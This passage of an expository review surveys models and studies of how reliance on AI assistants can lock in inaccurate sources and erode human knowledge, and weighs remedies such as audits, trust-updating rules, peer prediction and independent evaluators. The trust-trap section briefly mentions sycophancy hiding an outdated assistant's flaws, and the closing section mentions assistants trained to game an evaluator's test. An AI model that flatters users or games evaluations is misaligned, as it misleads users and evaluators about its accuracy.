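In the second row, members of the minority largely stop listening to one another and adopt an answer that mostly reflects the majority. With fast updating, the population ends up further from the best estimate than it would have without the AI, even though the AI treats everyone equally. Slow updating avoids this because the AI forms its first answer from people's original evidence, before they have influenced one another, and a slow AI preserves that answer.

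Slow updating also preserves bad training weights. If the majority supplied 90% of the training data and both groups put 20% of their weight on the AI, the majority's share would be 81% with fast updating and 89% with slow updating. A fast AI can still help in a particular setting, as it does in the first row of the table, so the theorem is not a general warning against speed. Its proof also covers a range of cases that must include very strong segregation. For groups of these sizes, that means cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, although Acemoglu and colleagues say this condition may be stricter than necessary.

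People in this model never learn how much to rely on the AI. They give it the same weight even when it makes their beliefs worse, so an inaccurate AI keeps its influence by assumption. The researchers leave learned reliance and competition between several such systems to future work.

### One global assistant or several local ones

The same paper compares a single AI system with local sources that each specialise in one topic, such as community newspapers or professional bodies. Two groups each have direct evidence about their own topic and none about the other's. Each local source learns only from the group with evidence about its topic. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that replacing these sources with one global AI worsens learning on at least one topic.

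The earlier numbers show why. Ideally, the answer on each topic would depend only on the evidence of the group informed about it. With no source to collect that evidence, the majority's has a 76% share in the answer on its topic, and the minority's has a 24% share on its own. If there are two local sources with a ρ of 0.5, and each group puts 20% of its weight on its own source and 10% on the other, the shares rise to 86% and 51%.

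A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so the majority has as much influence on the minority's topic as on its own. The two groups' shares on their own topics must therefore add up to 100%, so no global AI can match both 86% and 51%.

This depends heavily on assuming that a global system can't weight people differently by topic. A real assistant may learn its medical answers mostly from medical texts and its legal answers mostly from legal ones. The better it does this, the more it resembles a collection of local sources. Likewise, a local newspaper that repeated whatever the whole country believed would have no advantage over the assistant.

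### When accurate advice discourages learning

An assistant can also reduce what people know by giving them good advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of one's own situation to succeed. A doctor, for instance, has to understand both the disease and the patient. People who study their own situation also add a little to general knowledge, but this mostly benefits others, so they don't consider it when deciding how hard to study. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

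The AI in this model advises people only about their own situations. Better advice gives them less reason to study, so general knowledge declines. As an invented example, suppose people get the general part of a decision right 90% of the time and the personal part 60% of the time. They succeed when both parts are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of cases. An accurate AI raises accuracy on the personal part to 95%, which initially raises the success rate to 86%. If people study less and their accuracy on the general part eventually falls to 50%, the success rate drops to 48%. People are then worse off than before the AI arrived, unless the effort they save is worth more to them than the lost successes.

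Welfare becomes more likely to fall as accuracy rises, because improving advice that is already good adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to some limited level, then falls.

How much general knowledge is lost depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, a society can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none. More accurate AI advice raises the amount of general knowledge a society needs to avoid losing it all, and above a certain accuracy every such society loses it all. If effort responds less strongly, general knowledge still declines as the AI improves, but it doesn't suddenly collapse. The researchers suggest that medicine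 may be closer to the second case, because doctors must complete years of training whatever tools they have. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds in any profession.

People in this model know how accurate the AI is and weight its advice correctly. An inaccurate assistant would have little influence, and a more accurate one could replace it, but people would then study even less. The harm therefore doesn't come from entrenchment. Testing assistants for accuracy would not reveal it, because the assistant that scores best could do the most harm.

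### Evidence on dependence and lost skill

Studies from 2024 and 2025 offer some evidence that people learn less when they use AI. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who found that people who wrote with ChatGPT had more trouble remembering their own arguments and wrote more similar texts. Michael Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, particularly if they were young. In a longer study, Herman Budiyono and colleagues reported negative effects on how well language students in Indonesia write on their own.

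People also seem to be contributing less to shared knowledge. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for the same help. On Wikipedia, reading and writing appear to have declined in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But if programmers mainly stopped asking questions that others had already answered, little knowledge was lost. New and difficult questions matter most for the model, and a count of total activity doesn't separate them from the rest.

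AI can also help people apply what others know. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it improved the work of customer service agents by giving them relevant background information. But people who perform better with an assistant could still lose the ability to work without one. To measure dependence directly, researchers would need to take the assistant away after months of use and compare people's performance with that of similar people who never had it.

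### When users judge an assistant by how well it matches them

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, reliance responds to experience but not to evidence of accuracy. Each person in the model has a personal assistant that gradually updates its picture of her values as they change. The values that work best also change as social conditions do. She learns from experience, but conversations with the assistant pull her back towards the values she used to hold.

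The closer the assistant's picture of her values is to her current ones, the more she uses it, regardless of how well its advice fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which her values and the assistant's picture of them stay close to each other while both fall behind changes in the world.

If conditions change at a constant speed, she lags behind them by

(α + λ) / (λw)

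steps. Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With the model's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If α rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. Yet the assistant always trails her by 1/λ, or ten steps, so its agreement with her gives no sign that anything has changed. At the default rates of change and sensitivity to disagreement, she uses it 99.8% of the time in both cases.

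The model has no rival assistant, but its rule for use implies that a better one would be at a disadvantage. With α at 0.5, even a newcomer whose advice fitted present conditions perfectly would be so far from her outdated values that the rule gives it only a 75% chance of use. She would be more likely to use the old assistant, which is 130 steps out of date. Sycophancy would entrench the old assistant further by hiding its remaining differences from her.

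This model is about values, and it treats the values that suit present conditions as the right ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that an assistant that held people back from them could protect people. The model also leaves out differences in how capable assistants are. A person who asked factual questions and saw the outcomes would have a reason to switch that the people in this model lack.

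### What could weaken the loop

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, could work against lock-in. But people in their model already receive new evidence every round. Above the threshold, the weight of old opinions grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so somewhat more evidence would not prevent lock-in. Developers could do more by giving people's opinions less weight in training, for instance by relying more on programs and proofs that a computer can check. In the trust-trap model, outside evidence helps directly, because a person who learns from experience twice as fast halves her lag.

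The models lead to conflicting conclusions about frequent retraining because they make different assumptions about evidence. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues favour slow updating. In their model, the truth never changes and all the independent evidence arrives at the start, so later opinions add no new evidence. In the trust-trap model, the world keeps changing and old opinions go out of date, so faster updating helps, and raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 40 steps to 24. An assistant should therefore learn quickly about this year's tax rules, but more slowly about a settled historical question on which people increasingly repeat what it told them.

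Using several providers breaks the loop only if they learn from different people. Suppose 1,000 people share one assistant and the factor in the lock-in model is 1.1. If they divide equally between two assistants, and each assistant learns only from its own users, the factor for each falls to 0.55 and beliefs don't lock in. If both assistants learn from all 1,000 people, the factor is 1.1 again. Companies that train on the same public web pages are closer to the second case. A personal assistant that learns from a single user can lock in her beliefs only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself.

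Gains in accuracy help most when they add to what people collectively know. In one extension of the knowledge-collapse model, the AI produces some new general knowledge without human effort. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues think this assumption is most realistic where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs. In another extension, a better AI is also better at pooling what people have learned. This prevents the decline only if pooling improves fast enough to offset the drop in human effort. The balance will probably differ between fields, since a computer can check a new proof, but doctors have to observe patients to learn whether a new treatment works.

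## Ways to keep trust tied to verified accuracy

A listener can learn which source is more accurate only from answers that someone has checked. Remedies for entrenchment differ mainly in who checks the answers and how the results reach people choosing a source. When someone checks answers regularly, many remedies pass the newcomer test by letting a more accurate source displace the incumbent, but far fewer do when checks are rare. Checks are often rare. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

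### Lowering trust after each verified error

Computer scientists have a standard rule for learning which of several advisers to follow. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered it repeatedly. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the listener picks a source at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. When she learns the right answer, she updates the weight of every source, including those she didn't follow:

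new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The parameter η, which can be at most 1/2, sets how severely she penalizes an error.

| Round | Incumbent | Newcomer | Weights afterwards | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | 0.5 and 1 | 67% |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | 0.25 and 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0.125 and 0.5 | 80% |

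The mistake that both sources make in round 2 halves both weights, so it leaves their shares unchanged.

The rule comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the number of errors the listener makes beyond those of the best single source. If that source makes m errors and there are n sources, her expected number of errors is at most

(1 + η)m + (ln n)/η

If the listener knows there will be T questions and sets η to √(ln n / T), her expected regret is at most 2√(T ln n). With two sources, that is at most about 53 extra errors in 1,000 questions (5.3%), or 527 in 100,000 (0.5%). The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even if the sources copy one another. It depends partly on picking at random, because a listener who always sides with the weighted majority may make about twice as many errors as the best source.

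A newcomer can overtake the incumbent under this rule even if it starts with very little weight. Suppose it begins with 1% of the weight and is right 85% of the time, while the incumbent is right 75% of the time. With η at 0.1, the newcomer typically draws level after about 440 questions. The weights change only when the listener learns the truth, so if she learns it for only one question in 20, chosen at random, drawing level takes about 8,700 questions.

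The main drawback is that she needs every source's answer to each question she scores, as well as the correct answer. Without the correct answer, people tend to rely on agreement, as Chuang and colleagues found in the island experiment. Agreement can favour the dominant source.

### When smaller errors earn dominant trust

Many sources provide numbers, such as demand or rainfall forecasts, with errors of varying size. In *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability*, Guo, Jiang and Shen (2025) examine when the source with smaller errors ends up with nearly all of a decision-maker's trust. They treat trust as shares that add up to 100% across sources.

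Which source ends up with the most trust depends on how a person updates their trust. One rule moves a fixed amount of trust after each event from the source with the largest error to the source with the smallest. With two sources, the one that is closer to the truth more than half of the time ends up with almost all the trust. A second rule multiplies each source's trust by e^(−η × error), where η sets how strongly errors reduce trust, and then rescales the results so that total trust stays constant. Under this rule, the source with the smaller average error ends up with almost all the trust, provided that the gap between the average errors doesn't shrink towards zero, the errors have an upper limit and each event's errors are independent of earlier ones.

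These rules can produce different winners. Suppose one source misses by 1 on nine questions out of ten and by 30 on the tenth, while another always misses by 2. The first source is closer 90% of the time, so it wins under the fixed-step rule. But its average error is 3.9, so it loses under the exponential rule. A newcomer test therefore needs a measure of accuracy that suits the decision. Someone guessing how long a queue will take might prefer the first source, but an engineer setting the height of a flood barrier would not.

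A source can also remain the most trusted after a rival becomes more accurate. Suppose a source is ten percentage points less accurate than its rival for 1,000 questions, then improves until it is ten points more accurate. Under the exponential rule, it needs roughly another 1,000 questions to catch up in trust. Guo and colleagues adapt an older method that redistributes part of a source's trust to the others whenever that source makes an error. If each error redistributes 1% of the source's trust and η is 0.5, the improved source would typically catch up in fewer than 100 questions. However, the decision-maker never trusts the best source completely under this method.

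Both rules assume that she sees the truth after every event and has a forecast from every source, so we can conclude little from them about a user who checks one answer a month.

### How many answers an audit needs

An audit replaces constant feedback with a random sample of checked answers. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference between equally good sources, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. The usual formula for the number of answers she must check from each source is

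(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% she has chosen. She therefore needs about 200 answers per source, or 400 in total. If the sources were right 90% and 85% of the time, she would need about 680 per source.

Few individuals will ever check 200 answers from each source. A user who checks 1% of her answers would have to ask each source 20,000 questions, which would take more than five years at ten a day per source. But 400 people could check enough answers by each checking one at random and pooling the results.

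The auditor can avoid most of the checking by asking both sources the same questions and verifying only the answers on which they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their ranking doesn't change. With two possible answers and independent errors, these sources would disagree on 26% of questions, so she would still ask about 200 questions but check only about 52. This method shows which source is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is, and it misses every mistake they share.

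How she picks the questions matters as much as how many she checks. If she checks only answers that users complained about, she favours the source whose errors are hardest to notice. She can check medical answers more often than film trivia, as long as she weights each subject's results by how often people ask about it. She also has to keep the questions secret until the test so that no company can prepare for them. The records she checks answers against must be ones that neither source has influenced.

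Each user gains little from an audit, so users may wait for someone else to pay for it. A dominant company has little reason to fund a test that a rival might win. A newcomer has more reason to fund one, but could publish only the results it likes. Under the 5% standard, a newcomer no better than the incumbent could expect one significant result in its favour from every 40 audits. Publicly registering each audit before it starts would expose this selective publication. Large buyers such as hospitals have a clearer interest in accurate results, though they would have to repeat the audits for new versions and for each subject they care about.

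An audit large enough to rank sources may still be too small to discourage slant. In the earlier example, a newspaper did better by being honest only if readers learned the truth about at least 38% of reports. An auditor who checked 1% of them would expose few individual falsehoods, so to discourage slant she would have to rely on the damage from a poor published score.

### Planned exploration

An audit needs answers from the newcomer, but ordinary users may not be asking it any questions. Planned exploration sends a fixed share of questions to a source that currently looks worse, however bad its first answers were. This prevents the hot stove effect, in which people abandon a source after an unlucky start and so never learn how accurate it is.

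Suppose an office sends 5% of its questions to a newcomer. After 4,000 questions it has 200 of the newcomer's answers, enough for the audit above. If the newcomer is ten percentage points less accurate than the usual source, the trial has caused about 20 extra errors. If it is ten points more accurate and the office switches, the office will get ten fewer wrong answers in every 100 later questions in return for the time and money spent on checking. Staff could avoid the extra errors by putting the trial questions to both sources, but they would then have two answers to each question to deal with.

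A single user will often try other sources too rarely, since she takes on all the effort and risk while others can learn from her results. An employer or a shared service can spread the trials across many people and choose the questions at random. Someone still has to verify the answers, because if staff only report which ones they liked, the trials may favor the more agreeable source.

### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

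For some questions, the truth arrives too late or never. Economists and statisticians have designed payments that encourage honest reports even then. They build on proper scoring rules, which do need the truth. A scoring rule is proper if a source expects its best score when it states its real confidence. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

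The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. A rule that awarded her points equal to the probability she gave the actual outcome would reward exaggeration, because she would expect 0.70 points from claiming certainty and 0.58 from reporting 70%.

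When nobody will learn the truth, paying two sources for agreeing is a simple substitute for checking their accuracy, but it can reward them for saying what is expected instead of what they find. Suppose that two fact-checkers judge claims, 10% of which are false, and each is independently right 80% of the time. When one fact-checker's evidence suggests that a claim is false, there is only a 38% chance that her colleague will also judge it false. She is therefore more likely to be paid if she calls the claim true, which gives her much the same incentive as the newspaper that prints what its readers expect.

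In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method, called peer prediction. The organiser treats each verdict as a forecast of the colleague's verdict and scores it with a proper scoring rule. In this example, a verdict of "false" becomes a 38% forecast that the colleague will also say "false", and a verdict of "true" becomes a 22% forecast. The fact-checker who thinks the claim is false now expects a Brier penalty of 0.237 for honesty and 0.265 for lying.

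Honesty is her best choice only if her colleague is honest too. If both call every claim true without reading it, each gets an average penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.19 when both are honest. Later versions, beginning with work by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, compare agreement on the same question with agreement across different questions, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing.

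That correction doesn't remove errors that sources share on particular questions. Suppose two assistants built on the same model always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time, while a newcomer is right 90% of the time and errs independently. On questions with two equally common answers, the newcomer will agree with the assistants only 74% of the time, so a score based on agreement will rank it last even though it is the most accurate.

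The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, can reward a minority. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. In a standard example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 90% will agree. The other 35% say no, but they know the mistake is common and predict that 70% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 82% for yes and 15% for no. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by this predicted share, so yes earns −0.24 and no earns 0.87.

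The method needs many respondents, and it finds the right answer only if enough of them know it and expect others to be wrong. It fails if everyone has the same misconception. Peer prediction and the truth serum both reward people for reporting what they believe, even if they are wrong. They work without checking and suit independent witnesses. They are a poor way to compare AI assistants, because the assistants' errors often coincide and an accurate newcomer could easily lose.

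### Letting people see who was right

People can also share verified results and decide for themselves whom to follow. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) tested this with groups of 12 people. Over 20 rounds, participants looked at scatter plots and estimated the correlation, a measure of how closely the points follow a line. Some saw clear plots and others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers, but nobody knew who had which. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled who saw which kind of plot, so someone with poor information could suddenly become one of the best sources.

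The first experiment had 719 participants. Some worked alone, some saw the answers of three fixed neighbours, and some chose up to three people to follow. The last group also saw everyone's scores after each round and could then change whom they followed. Their individual errors were 17% smaller than those of people with fixed neighbours, and 36% smaller in the last five rounds of each half, once people had had time to adapt.

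The second experiment, with 702 participants, varied the feedback. People who saw only their own scores made errors 7% smaller than people who saw no scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing them everyone's scores reduced errors by a further 20%. A person's performance also correlated more strongly with their number of followers when everyone's scores were visible (0.62) than when people saw only their own (0.3) or none (0.2).

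After the reshuffle, the networks became slightly less centralised for a time while people looked for better sources, then adapted to the new distribution of information. This comes close to passing the newcomer test, but the conditions were favourable because participants learned the correct answer after every round and could see the scores of people they had never followed. In the researchers' simulations, adding noise to the scores gradually removed the networked groups' advantage, until they did no better than the averaged answers of unconnected individuals.

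Seeing what others choose is a poor substitute for seeing how well their choices worked. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searched for a moving resource in an immersive virtual setting. Groups did better than individuals only when members could continuously see one another's payoffs. When members could see only one another's locations, groups did worse than individuals. An assistant's user count is more like the location information than the payoffs, because it shows how many people use the assistant rather than how often it is right.

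Even with good feedback, a group can become less accurate by relying on too few people. When Almaatouq and colleagues averaged the estimates of only the best past performers, the results improved at first as they dropped the weakest members. With fewer than about four people left, the estimates became more variable and eventually less accurate. In a simulation in *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks*, the more strictly agents dropped poor performers, the worse the group did in the long run, although it still did better than agents who decided alone.

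### What interface changes do

A company can change how its assistant presents answers without waiting for users to organise audits. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts these changes into those that make users consider the evidence themselves and those that show users how reliable the system is.

One way to keep trust tied to accuracy is to make people reflect before they judge an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced both a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding.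 Combining the two exercises may have been worse than using one. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective design.

Letting people ask for advice only when they want it seems less promising. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether photographs matched, with an AI's help. They followed its advice, right or wrong, more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its correct advice. Their overall performance didn't change significantly.

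Stated confidence is the main change of the second kind, and its effects depend on the design. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing several ways of showing an assistant's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual words and word fragments made people agree with the AI more, while marking it on relations within the answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some people may have treated the AI's doubts as a substitute for checking the answer. In earlier trials described in *PaperTrail* (2026), marking words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

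Accurate confidence scores bring trust closer to actual accuracy but don't improve decisions, according to research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). If an assistant assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 20 are wrong, the scores are accurate, but the user still doesn't know which 20 to reject.

Links to evidence make answers easier to check. One experiment, which both of those papers cite, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But Biswas and Lin point to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim. In Biswas's simulation, making checking easier helped less than letting people see that others check. She suggests testing this prediction in the field.

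Warnings are easy to add, but evidence on whether they work is conflicting. *PaperTrail* cites a trial suggesting that simple, permanent disclaimers could be effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a 2026 randomized trial in *Medical Education* whose title states that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fail.

Researchers have to measure separately how a design change affects people's responses to right and wrong advice. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports a trial of an AI with a warmer, more personal manner. People switched from a wrong answer to the warmer AI's right one in 39.4% of cases, compared with 26.3% without the change, but they also switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 32.3% of cases, compared with 24.2%. Measuring only the first kind of switch would have made the warmer version look like an improvement.

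Interface changes can reduce the harm done by an inaccurate assistant, but on their own they don't help a newcomer earn trust, because a user who pauses before accepting an answer still learns nothing about a rival she hasn't consulted. The company that controls the interface also has little reason to add friction that might drive her to a rival.

### Evaluators, public records and choice screens

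When people rarely check accuracy themselves, the most promising remedy is an independent evaluator who checks once for everyone. As of late 2026, much of the public evidence on assistants' accuracy comes from occasional studies. Those by the European Broadcasting Union, Forum AI, and Suzgun and colleagues asked different questions and counted errors differently, so a user can't combine their results into a track record. A useful record would need new questions each month, the same scoring for every assistant, separate results by subject, and a clear statement of how uncertain each ranking is.

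Some public rankings measure people's preferences rather than accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers launched in 2023, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Hiding the names removes the advantage of a famous brand, so a newcomer can rise quickly. But voters often can't tell whether an answer is true, so an agreeable or well-written one may win even if it's false.

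Choice screens make rivals more visible but give users no information about accuracy. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer Android users a choice of search engine and browser. The Bing experiment suggests that such a screen does little unless people have already tried the alternative. A choice screen for assistants might do more if it appeared after users had tried the alternatives and showed verified accuracy scores. It could strengthen the incumbent if it listed assistants by popularity.

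Having several providers keeps alternatives available and lets users compare answers. Disagreement between two assistants is a quick sign that an answer needs checking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, especially when the providers have learned from the same people and records. It is stronger evidence when they have learned from separate, well-informed groups. Competition alone doesn't pass the newcomer test, since users may switch for reasons other than accuracy.

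A trusted evaluator can itself become a dominant source. If everyone relies on its scores, a mistake in them reaches everyone, and companies will train their assistants to do well on its test. A second evaluator that chooses its own questions and checks the answers against different records can reveal such mistakes. Both evaluators should publish their past questions and answers so that others can repeat the work, and should not use those questions again.

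Published scores can work even if only some new users act on them. In the earlier urn examples, an accurate newcomer could catch up if a minority of new users chose by accuracy, though that minority had to be larger when everyone else followed the crowd more closely. Those users had to test both sources themselves, but a reliable public record would let them read the results instead.
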